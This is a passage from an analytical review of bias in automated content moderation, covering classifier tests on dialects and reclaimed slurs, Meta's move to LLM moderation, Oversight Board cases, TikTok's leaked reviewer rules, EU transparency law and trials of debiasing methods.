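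The keyword list did even better on false positives. It flagged no harmless Hindi posts because its Hindi words were in a different script and matched nothing. Any system that flags nothing in a language has a false positive rate of zero there. The list also missed all of the implicit hate.

Counting only misses is just as misleading. PolyGuard missed just 0.7% of the implicit hate in English, but it also flagged 60.7% of the harmless posts. People who reply to abuse by quoting it would lose many of their posts under such a system.

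A false positive silences the author of a post, while a miss leaves the target of abuse without protection. The author and the target often belong to the same community, because much of the abuse people receive is in their own language. If a platform raises its threshold for flagging posts in a dialect to avoid silencing the dialect's speakers, it may therefore leave more abuse against them online. With the keyword list, languages with more matching words had more false positives and fewer misses, so adding words to the list would mostly replace misses with false positives.

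A system can also flag many harmless posts and miss a lot of hate in the same language. The researchers say PolyGuard did both in Arabic, where it flagged 69.0% of harmless posts, its highest rate for any language, and missed 15.9% of implicit hate, its second highest. Their shuffling test supports only half of that claim. PolyGuard's false positive rates varied between languages by 12.3 points, less than the 12.6 expected by chance, so the test doesn't show that it flagged harmless posts more often in Arabic than in other languages.

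### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs test whether a system can distinguish two uses of the same word. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general LLMs, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, against women, gay men or Black people. At least five members of the targeted group had labelled each post. The systems' overall agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all the systems did no better than chance on the slur against Black people.

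About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, which was designed to check chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the systems. Labellers were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a system that sees only the text can't know. A careful person without that information might also have mistaken some of the posts for attacks. Most of the models were from 2024, so the results don't show how the best current LLMs would do.

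In one test, Chance and Chang added a statement to the written rule for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average estimated probability that a post broke the rule fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change would therefore leave up more reclaimed posts, but also some real attacks.

Röttger and colleagues ran HateCheck on four systems in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were classifiers they had trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets, and two were commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja.

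| System | Reclaimed slurs judged correctly | Harmless swearing judged correctly | All hateful posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson classifier | 39.5% | 99.0% | 75.5% |
| Founta classifier | 33.3% | 100% | 65.5% |
| Perspective | 28.4% | 98.0% | 89.5% |
| SiftNinja | 18.5% | 100% | 9.0% |

The two classifiers and Perspective distinguished harmless swearing from hateful swearing, but SiftNinja did not, catching only 1.4% of the hateful posts that used swearwords. All four systems treated most reclaimed slurs as attacks. SiftNinja flagged more than four fifths of them, even though it missed 91% of the hateful posts. People who used those slurs among themselves would have lost posts under SiftNinja and received almost no protection from it.

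The scores of roughly 18% to 40% come from only 81 posts containing five slurs, and the averages depend on that mix, so they don't estimate how the systems performed on real platforms. SiftNinja scored 18.5% by classifying 15 posts correctly, all containing the sexist insult, and it got every post with the other four slurs wrong. It would have scored much higher on a set with more examples of that insult.

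More recent systems still struggle with the same posts. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so it may have been in the model's training data and given it an advantage. Röttger and colleagues point out that a good result on a test suite shows only that a system lacks the particular weakness tested.

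### Drag queens and photographs of women

Outsiders can also test a system on material from real people, which captures habits of speech that a template would miss. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective, which rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Many LGBTQ people trade mock insults, partly to cope with hostility, and Perspective scored such words regardless of that purpose.

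This wasn't a matched test, because drag queens and white nationalists write about different things. The study also used Perspective's toxicity score, which measures rudeness and disrespect. A white nationalist can argue politely that other races are inferior and get a low score. So the result may mainly show that a rudeness score is a poor guide to harm, and not so much that Perspective failed at its own task. A website that removed posts based on that score could still have taken down drag queens' posts while leaving white nationalists' posts up.

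Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw won't directly help its users move to another service. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Chance and Chang describe a wider move by platforms to LLMs that apply written rules. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat the earlier tests on it, and the results of those tests can't be used to tell whether its replacements are fairer.

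The Guardian's *‘There is no standard’* (2023) reported that AI tools rated photos of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable photos of men, especially if they showed nipples, pregnant bellies or exercise. The Pulitzer Center, a partner in the investigation, described tests on medical pictures from the US National Cancer Institute, including one showing how to carry out a clinical breast examination. Google's image classifier gave that picture the highest score for "raciness", Microsoft's rated it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classified it as "explicit nudity".

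The medical picture is persuasive because hardly anyone would call it sexual. Comparisons between men and women are harder to interpret, since a tester can't change only the sex of the person in a photograph as easily as one word in a sentence. The scores are also from early 2023, so they don't show how the three companies' current classifiers perform. A high score alone doesn't show that any platform hid a picture, because each platform decides what to do with the scores.

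### Labels, missing data or the rule

Suppose a service flags half of the harmless posts in one dialect. The cause could be mistaken labels, too few harmless posts in that dialect in the training data, or a rule that forbids certain words however people use them. A tester would see the same 50% in all three cases.

Röttger and colleagues say that their HateCheck tests give only indirect insight into the source of a classifier's weakness. For example, the Davidson and Founta classifiers were the same kind of model, but on reclaimed uses of the n-word, the Davidson classifier was right 89.5% of the time and the Founta classifier was always wrong. Much of the difference must have come from the training data. But the two datasets contain different posts as well as different labels, so the test can't separate the effect of the labellers from the effect of how the posts were collected. The evidence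 on African American English has the same problem.

Hartmann and colleagues suspect that "gay" raises commercial services' scores because most training posts containing the word were labeled as hate. This is plausible, since 85% of the HateXplain posts they used for swapping, all of which named a minority in neutral terms, had that label. But most of the companies don't say what they trained their services on. Even if the suspicion is right, the hate labels on those training posts could all be correct.

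Testers can examine a system's written rule if the company publishes it. LlamaGuard 3, a moderation model from Meta, defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people. Friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't fit that definition, so when the model flags it, the error probably doesn't come from the written rule. ShieldGemma's rule explicitly prohibits racial slurs, so that model may be following its instructions when it flags a reclaimed one. Chance and Chang say they can't tell whether the poor results on language reclaimed by Black people come from training data, labelling or the way such language appears online.

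Each cause needs a different remedy. Better labellers won't help if the rule itself bans the word, nor will a better rule if the classifier was trained on very few posts in the dialect. Identifying the cause requires access to the training posts and their labels, and ideally the ability to change either and retrain the system.

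## What platform records, inquiries and users report

Companies hold the training posts, the labels and the record of who decided each case. They publish summaries of these records and occasionally give investigators closer access. Leaked documents and users' reports fill in some of what the companies leave out. This evidence is less controlled than an experiment, but it concerns real systems and sometimes shows which human decision went wrong.

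### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside firms that supply reviewers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one such firm and describes the new tools as built on LLMs. Meta (2026) promised to deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed current methods. People would still train and evaluate the systems and make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

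Meta's early published results were mostly about fraud. One system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. People can usually agree on whether a website is a fake shop, so these results are weak evidence of how well such systems handle jokes, reclaimed slurs or political speech, where reviewers' knowledge and attitudes matter more.

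The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the share could pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Two summaries of the article, Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* in Ukrainian and 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) in Chinese, say the replacement happened "this year", meaning 2026. A third, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, dates it to 2025, which fits less well with the March announcement.

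Reviewers still influence these models, because Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Appeal decisions are probably better labels than first verdicts, since somebody has reviewed the post again, but they cover only the cases that users appealed. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups. Group A appeals 40% of the removals, group B appeals 10%, and every appeal succeeds. The model then gets 400 corrected examples from group A and 100 from group B. Anyone counting successful appeals would also wrongly conclude that the platform had treated group A four times as badly.

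Appeals can also make a mistake look more certain. If a reviewer who doesn't know a dialect rejects a justified appeal, the training data contains a wrong label that two decisions appear to support.

Meta says in its tests the LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It gave these figures to the Financial Times in June and called them the latest results in a statement to the Guardian in November. By June it had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It is unclear which of the two models the figures describe.

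Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Users also find it harder to get these mistakes corrected, and some moderation teams have lost half their staff. An insider had already told the Financial Times that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism and says users can appeal.

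These employees are anonymous, have watched colleagues lose their jobs, and gave no error rates. Their account is still useful because employees see complaints that outsiders don't. Independent tests found the weakness these employees describe in other LLMs too, some of which could barely tell hateful posts from harmless ones in Hindi or Arabic.

Meta's figures and the employees' account could both be right. A 13% fall in the error rate would still mean 74% more mistakes if the models judged twice as many posts as people had (2 × 0.87 = 1.74). Meta doesn't make clear whether the 13% refers to a rate or to a number of mistakes on the same set of posts.

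Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, also recorded a rise in removals. It counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026). These counts are weak evidence about the new AI systems because they depend on how many cases the group hears about, which may have grown with publicity. They also don't show how many of the takedowns were mistakes or whether an LLM made them.

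How often a person reviews an appeal is also uncertain. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people whose accounts Meta had wrongly deleted often had no way to appeal except through more AI. Meta had said in March that people would make the final decision on such appeals. Both could be true if people make every final decision but many users never get past an automated first stage. Reviewers would then correct fewer of the model's mistakes than the policy suggests, leaving fewer corrections for training the next model.

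### What an average error figure hides

An average can improve while a smaller group gets worse treatment. In this invented example, people and an LLM each judge 100,000 posts in two languages.

| | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 90,000 | 4,500 (5%) | 3,600 (4%) |
| Language B | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 750 (7.5%) |
| Both | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,350 |

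The LLM makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, the same improvement that Meta reports. But speakers of language B face 50% more mistakes than before, which creates a gap between the languages where there was none. Meta's figure is consistent with this outcome, but also with one in which the LLM helped speakers of the smaller language most.

Meta's figure for wrongful removals has the same weakness. The company states in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Because nearly all posts are harmless, this is close to a false positive rate. A rate this low can still mean many mistakes, since even 0.05% of 200 billion posts is 100 million.

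A low overall error rate can also hide a large difference between groups. If 1% of posts were in a language where Meta wrongly removed one post in 100, and the rate in all other languages was 0.08%, the overall rate would be about 0.09%. Meta could truthfully report a rate below 0.1% even though it was removing harmless posts in that language at more than 12 times the rate in other languages.

The number of mistakes also depends on who decides what counts as one. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that, before deployment, it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This comparison guards against careless errors, but not against blind spots that the experienced reviewers share with the reviewers whose decisions trained the model.

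Meta's records show how much reviewers' verdicts can move a statistic. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples behind the estimate. Users may have been seeing no more nudity than before. Meta did not publish a breakdown by language or country, so outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier labels were wrong everywhere or mainly in some places.

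The company is starting to use AI for these estimates too, so one model's mistakes may hide another's if both learned from the same labels.

Meta also says that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. This is an advance if it protects people who previously had no protection, but coverage figures do not measure how accurate the systems are.

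#### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board is a body of human rights experts that Meta funds but does not run. It reviews individual moderation decisions and advises the company on its rules. Its September 2024 paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, warned companies against judging models by tests that combine languages and give English too much weight. When Meta announced its plans in March 2026, the board's co-chairs responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the possible benefits, including better moderation in languages with little training data, but urged Meta to publish test results that show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, not just on average.

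On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies should use LLMs for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the board asks for evidence on how LLMs compare with older classifiers and reviewers, which cases should go to people, how to prevent bias, and how outsiders could audit the systems. The board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to answer questions that can't be answered with black-box tests. Because that access is confidential, other researchers may be unable to check the board's conclusions against the data.

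### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

An earlier inquiry found what looks like label bias in a deployed system. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review, and Meta commissioned one from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. BSR's report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, published in September 2022, concluded that Meta's conduct had an "adverse human rights impact" on Palestinians and other Arabic-speaking users (quoted in Dawn's *Meta urged to lift ban on word shaheed*).

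BSR, which had access to company data and staff, found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had proactively detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. As a result, Arabic speakers faced more wrongful removals, and people attacked in Hebrew posts got less protection. People decided which language would have a classifier, and that decision led to unequal treatment before any labeller had judged a post.

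Labellers seem to have added to the problem. Meta did not always send Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. It attributed this partly to the dialect being less common and partly to the classifier having learned from reviewers' decisions, which meant it probably reproduced their errors. This matches the theoretical prediction that labellers who do not understand a dialect will produce biased labels, and that a classifier trained on those labels will learn the bias. The Arabic-speaking reviewers CDT interviewed in 2024 were still receiving posts in dialects they did not speak.

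One mistake could be traced to a worker at an outside contractor, who added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a list of blocked terms. The worker had taken names from a US government list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, which was at the centre of the events people were posting about. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results. The software applied the block correctly, so one person's entry affected everyone who used the name.

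BSR found no intentional bias against any group at Meta. It did find unintentional bias, which arose from the way the company's rules and practices combined with outside circumstances, including US law. Meta bases its list of dangerous organisations partly on US government lists, and Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians had more reason than Israelis to mention a listed organisation when discussing everyday politics. Some of the difference in removals would therefore have remained even if the classifier and reviewers had applied Meta's rules without error.

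BSR's account of the classifier is an informed judgement. BSR did not retrain the Arabic classifier on labels from Palestinian speakers, so it could not measure how much of the error came from the reviewers and how much from a shortage of Palestinian posts. Still, the account is the most direct statement by investigators with inside access that reviewers' ignorance probably passed into a platform's classifier.

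### A rule about one word

The unequal results in Meta's treatment of the word "shaheed" came from the written rule itself. The Arabic word, which many other languages have borrowed, is usually translated into English as "martyr". People also use it for someone who dies in an accident, a natural disaster or a war, and in some Muslim communities it is a personal name.

Meta keeps a list of people and organisations it designates as dangerous, including terrorists and major drug traffickers. It presumed that calling anyone on the list "shaheed" was praise, and removed every such post it found. Its rules normally allow people to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn those on the list, but Meta did not apply these exceptions to "shaheed". A journalist who used the word this way in a news report could lose the post and receive a severe strike, which leads to account suspension more quickly.

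In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (March 2024), the Oversight Board called Meta's rule on the word overbroad and found that it disproportionately affected speakers of Arabic and other languages that use "shaheed". Meta had told the board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It had also admitted that it might be removing a lot of speech not meant as praise, "particularly among Arabic speakers".

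Employees had seen the problem years earlier. Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020 but did not agree on a replacement, and it asked the board for advice in February 2023. The rule therefore stayed in force for more than three years after the company began to doubt it.

Even a reviewer who spoke perfect Arabic and recognised a post as a news report would have had to remove it. According to Meta's reply to the board, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, the company trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions and automatically reassesses many of these classifiers for accuracy after each human review. A classifier that left the news report up would presumably have been counted as wrong, and the next round of training would have pushed it towards removing such reports.

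Meta also deliberately sends reviewers the kinds of content on which its classifiers do badly. This is an efficient way to improve a classifier if the reviewers are right. But if they misread a dialect that the classifier also handles badly, their mistakes in that dialect have extra influence on the classifier.

The board did not measure how many of the removals were unjustified, and a large number of removals does not show that most were mistakes. The board relied on the word's many meanings, consultations and Meta's admission. Some outsiders thought the old rule was worth keeping. CyberWell objected in *Meta’s Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* that the board's proposal would weaken action against posts that glorify attacks. The board acknowledged that extremists use the word to praise killers.

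The disagreement was partly about how much else a post must contain before Meta removes it. Meta had suggested six signs of violence, any of which would count against a post that used the word for someone on the list. The board proposed three: a picture of a weapon, a statement about carrying or using one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. Meta's staff tested the new guidance on real posts from the main countries concerned. In July 2024 Meta accepted the board's version, saying that with these three signs it could catch the most potentially harmful content without removing too much speech. It published no error rates from the test.

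The board also asked Meta to publish accuracy figures for its classifiers under this policy, so that people could compare them between languages or regions. Meta refused, saying it would continue to assess accuracy internally but, because of unspecified limitations, did "not intend to collect and share this data". Without such figures, Arabic speakers and researchers cannot find out whether the new rule has reduced the difference.

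#### Protection that depended on news coverage

People's choices can also determine whom an automated system protects. Meta stores copies of forbidden images in banks so that software can find and remove other copies. In 2024 the board examined two nude images that AI had made or altered, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had already added the first to a bank, but it added the second only after the board asked about it. Meta said that it had relied on news reports to identify the American image and that the Indian image had received no news coverage.

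These two cases establish the reason for the difference, which removal statistics usually can't, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Any practice that relies on press coverage will tend to leave out women whom journalists don't write about, and software that matches images perfectly will repeat the omission whenever someone posts another copy.

### TikTok's instructions on appearance, poverty and disability

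Two leaks showed that TikTok had given reviewers openly discriminatory instructions. In December 2019, the German outlet netzpolitik.org reported that TikTok had told reviewers to limit the reach of videos by people it considered vulnerable to bullying, including people with facial disfigurements, autism or Down's syndrome. Some of these videos could be seen only in the uploader's own country, and others stopped appearing in the main recommendation feed after a certain number of views. Reviewers had to guess from a short clip whether someone had a disability.

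In March 2020 the Intercept, an American news site, published further internal documents. The documents contained instructions for reviewers to keep videos out of the recommendation feed if the people in them had an "abnormal body shape", "ugly facial looks" or too many wrinkles, or if the surroundings looked poor, such as a slum or a house with cracked walls. The stated reason was that such videos were less attractive and could put off new users.

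TikTok described the disability rule as a blunt, temporary response to bullying. It said most of the instructions in the Intercept's documents were no longer in use or had apparently never been in force, but the Intercept's sources said reviewers had been applying them until at least late 2019. The documents are good evidence of what somebody at the company wrote, but they cannot show how consistently reviewers followed the instructions or how many people lost viewers.

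One set of instructions was meant for protection and the other for marketing, but both reduced people's audiences because of who they were. If decisions made under these instructions were used as training labels for which videos to recommend, a model could keep hiding the same people after TikTok withdrew the instructions. The leaks do not show that TikTok trained a model on these decisions.

Appeals would probably not have revealed the practice. Users can complain when a video disappears, but when it gets few views they usually have no way of knowing that a reviewer limited its reach. TikTok's records of successful appeals would therefore have contained little trace of these decisions, however many there were.

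### What users say about removals

Surveys can reach people who never appeal. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked American social media users whether platforms had removed their posts or accounts, and what the posts had been about. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported removals more often than other participants did.

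The groups had lost very different content. Conservatives often described posts that platforms had removed for offensive content, hate speech or misinformation, including misinformation about Covid-19. Transgender people described posts about transgender or queer issues, and posts that platforms had treated as adult content even though the posts seemed to follow the rules. Black people often described posts about racism or racial justice. Haimson and colleagues concluded that many of the conservatives' posts had been removed in line with the platforms' rules, while many of the removals affecting transgender and Black people had been mistakes or had fallen into grey areas.

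The answers suggest that some people lost posts that broke the rules while others lost posts that didn't. Counting removals would miss this difference, because the three groups look alike in the number of people affected. A platform that tried to equalise removals between groups would treat their complaints as the same problem.

But the conclusion rests on people's own descriptions. Few participants will describe their own post as hateful, and some will misremember it or not know why the platform removed it. Haimson and colleagues could not look up the original posts, so they judged from these descriptions whether a removal had followed the rules. People who were angry about a removal may also have been more willing to answer.

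How often people post also affects how many of them report a removal. If a platform removes 1% of posts at random, someone who posts 20 times a year has an 18% chance of losing at least one, while someone who posts 200 times has an 87% chance. A group whose members post more will therefore report more removals even if the platform treats every post identically. The survey could not separate this effect from a difference in treatment, or show whether a classifier, a reviewer or hostile reports from other users had led to a removal.

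Self-reports are more reliable about the kinds of posts that platforms remove. If many transgender users independently describe losing similar photographs or posts about their identity, an auditor knows which posts to look for. The platform's records could then show how many such posts it removed and who or what made each decision.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires companies to disclose some of the information these inquiries had to request. The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

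A platform that removes a post or reduces its visibility because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must normally tell the user why, and whether automation played a part. Users would once have had little chance of noticing that a post had been made less visible. The requirement may not cover every case like TikTok's, because a company could argue that it left a video out of a recommendation feed based on its general ranking preferences, not because the video had broken a rule.

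Users can complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decisions on complaints, and it may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Some of Meta's users have described an appeal system run entirely by AI, which would break this rule if it operated in the EU. But the law doesn't require a person to judge the post before seeing the machine's answer. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions, so a reviewer who quickly confirms a long list of automated rejections might satisfy the wording while correcting very few mistakes. Users who are still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator.

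The largest platforms must also publish reports twice a year. For each official EU language, these must include the number of human moderators, their qualifications, and indicators of the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Meta refused to give the Oversight Board a similar breakdown in 2024.

The first reports showed how unevenly companies can distribute their staff across languages. In its autumn 2023 report, X (formerly Twitter) listed 2,294 people who moderated in English, 81 in German and 52 in French. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much content is posted in each language, and many people in the EU post in English. They still show a shortage, and a company with only a few reviewers in a language can't easily find out whether those reviewers share a prejudice or a gap in their knowledge.

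Accuracy figures are harder to interpret than staff numbers. TikTok's figure for its automated decisions in the EU is 97.6%, but accuracy could be lower in some languages. If 95% of the decisions were in languages where TikTok was right 98% of the time, it would have been right only 90% of the time in the rest. A breakdown by language would show the difference, provided that the verdicts used to measure accuracy were correct.

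The duty also leaves out some of the people for whom the evidence of bias is strongest. Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi and Turkish are not official EU languages, so platforms don't have to publish staffing or accuracy figures for them, even though millions of EU residents speak Arabic or Turkish. The figures also don't show differences within a language, such as those between dialects.

A separate part of the law could help fill this gap. It lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, including discrimination. In principle, a researcher could ask for a random sample of decisions on Arabic posts, along with the reviewers' verdicts, and have speakers of each dialect judge the posts again without seeing what the platform had decided.

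## Trials of ways to reduce inherited bias

To stop classifiers from treating one group more harshly than others, researchers have tried changing the training procedure, the way they combine labels, the help people get while judging posts, and the rule those people apply. Most of these trials measure success against labels from the same kind of people whose judgement raised the concern. A better score can therefore mean either that the bias has shrunk or that the classifier copies it more closely.

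### Changing the training

Relabelling a large dataset is slow and expensive, so engineers would prefer to keep the labels and remove the bias during training. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to do this with adversarial training. Their program turns each tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier uses the numbers to predict the label, and a second small classifier, the adversary, uses them to predict whether the tweet is in African American English. Training adjusts the numbers to push the adversary towards random guessing while keeping the label as predictable as possible.

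On the Founta dataset, this lowered the rate at which the classifier wrongly called tweets in African American English abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%. On a separate collection of 20,000 tweets, which the researchers assumed were all harmless, the rate fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Accuracy fell by about one point.

The method failed on the Davidson dataset, where the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues point out that labellers had called 97% of the test tweets in African American English toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. But the small test can't fully explain the failure, because the same classifier did slightly worse on the 20,000 other tweets (24.3% against 23.7%). The training tweets had the same shortage of harmless examples in the dialect.

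The adversary could also still detect the dialect fairly well. Its accuracy fell by at most about ten points, and reducing it further made the classifier much worse at recognising abuse.

Another drawback of hiding the dialect is that a fair reader would want to know it. Labellers became less harsh when Sap and colleagues told them a tweet's dialect. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) therefore used the dialect instead of hiding it as Xia and colleagues had, in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*. If their general classifier flags a tweet and a dialect program identifies it as African American English, the tweet goes to a specialist classifier for the final decision. The specialist classifier was trained on a large collection of tweets by African American users.

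The specialist receives only flagged tweets, so it can cancel a flag but never add one. Adding it to a classifier can therefore reduce false positives, but it can also increase misses. On the Founta dataset, the false positive rate for African American English fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, and overall accuracy stayed at 94.3%. However, only about 17 of the test tweets in that dialect were labeled harmless, so the average drop over ten training runs was less than one tweet. The system still flagged tweets in African American English 3.2 times as often as those in standard English.

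The drawback was clearer on a combined dataset for detecting hate speech. False positives for African American English fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the miss rate rose from 52% to 80%. Halevy and colleagues treat a rise in misses as a possible sign of success, because some of the missed tweets may never have been hateful. They read all 17 African American English tweets that the system misclassified in one run. Of the ten misses, they thought five were harmless tweets with a wrong label, two were unclear and three were toxic, including two that attacked Black people, the group the remedy was meant to help.

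They also tested MinDiff, which penalises a classifier for scoring the two dialects differently and so resembles the constraints in the recovery theorems. On the Founta dataset, the classifier trained with MinDiff had an average F1 score of 42.9, compared with 89.6 for an ordinary classifier, and its score varied widely from run to run.

#### Correcting the labels instead

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic methods like these with changing the labels. One automatic method trained a simple model on dialect alone and encouraged the main classifier to learn what dialect alone could not explain. Two others discarded two thirds of the training tweets. One dropped tweets whose labels were easy to predict, and the other kept the tweets that were hardest for a classifier.

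To correct labels, the researchers had GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels. The last two columns of the table come from a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their race.

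| Training method | False positive rate, African American English | Tweets flagged, African American authors | Tweets flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Discounting dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Dropping predictable tweets | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Keeping the hardest tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

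Changing the labels reduced dialect bias the most and left the smallest gap between Black and white authors, 3.7 points instead of 5.4, but it lowered F1 by 0.7 points. Keeping the hardest tweets reduced dialect bias almost as much, but the classifier then flagged Black authors 1.8 times as often as white authors, slightly above the original classifier's 1.7 times.

The trial's design weakens its support for relabelling. A program did the relabelling, and it only changed labels from toxic to harmless and only for one dialect. This would probably have reduced that dialect's false positives somewhat whichever tweets it chose, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with changing 954 labels at random. GPT-3 also removed some swearwords as it rewrote tweets, so part of the effect concerns swearing. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average.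 Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method on real platforms and recommend that speakers of the dialect do the labelling, which their trial did not test.

### Combining several people's labels

When several people label each post, most datasets keep only the majority label, which discards the views of people who are regularly outvoted. This can also make labels inconsistent, because two posts with the same phrase may go to panels that happen to judge it differently.

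In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) kept every labeller's verdicts and trained a model to predict each person's verdicts separately. They used the Gab posts from the study of stereotypes, which had 18 labellers. Most of the model is shared, so it learns about language from all the posts, but it has a separate output for each labeller. The model predicts all 18 labellers' verdicts on a post and takes the majority.

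F1 was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels, and training took only about two minutes longer. Precision rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, but the share of hateful posts caught fell from 68.8% to 60.0%, so a platform would remove fewer harmless posts and leave more hate online. The predicted votes also show where people are likely to disagree, which may be the more useful gain. Disagreement among the predicted votes was over three times as high when the final verdict was wrong as when it was right, so it could help decide which posts to send to a reviewer.

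Training a separate output for each labeller works badly when some of them labelled very few posts. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group labellers who tend to agree with each other and train one output per group. The grouping doesn't require information about who the labellers are. In hate speech datasets in 13 languages, their best method averaged an F1 of 73.9, against 61.2 for training on majority labels.

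Two very low baseline scores account for about half of that gain. In isiZulu, the classifier trained on majority labels scored 21.0, roughly what a program would get by giving every post the same label. In English it scored 47.4, about what it would get by never flagging anything. Without those two languages, the average gain falls from 12.7 points to 6.3. The grouping also seems to add little. In the six languages where Belay and colleagues could compare the same kind of model both ways, it averaged 72.1 with grouping and 71.5 without. Separate outputs may still be worthwhile, but the test measured how well they reproduced the majority's labels, so it can't show that minority views had any more influence.

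Jury learning lets a platform choose whose predicted votes count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person in a pool of 17,280 would rate a new comment. The training data were 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from the pool, who had also given details such as their race, gender and politics. The platform specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom six are women and four are Black. The program draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median jury's result.

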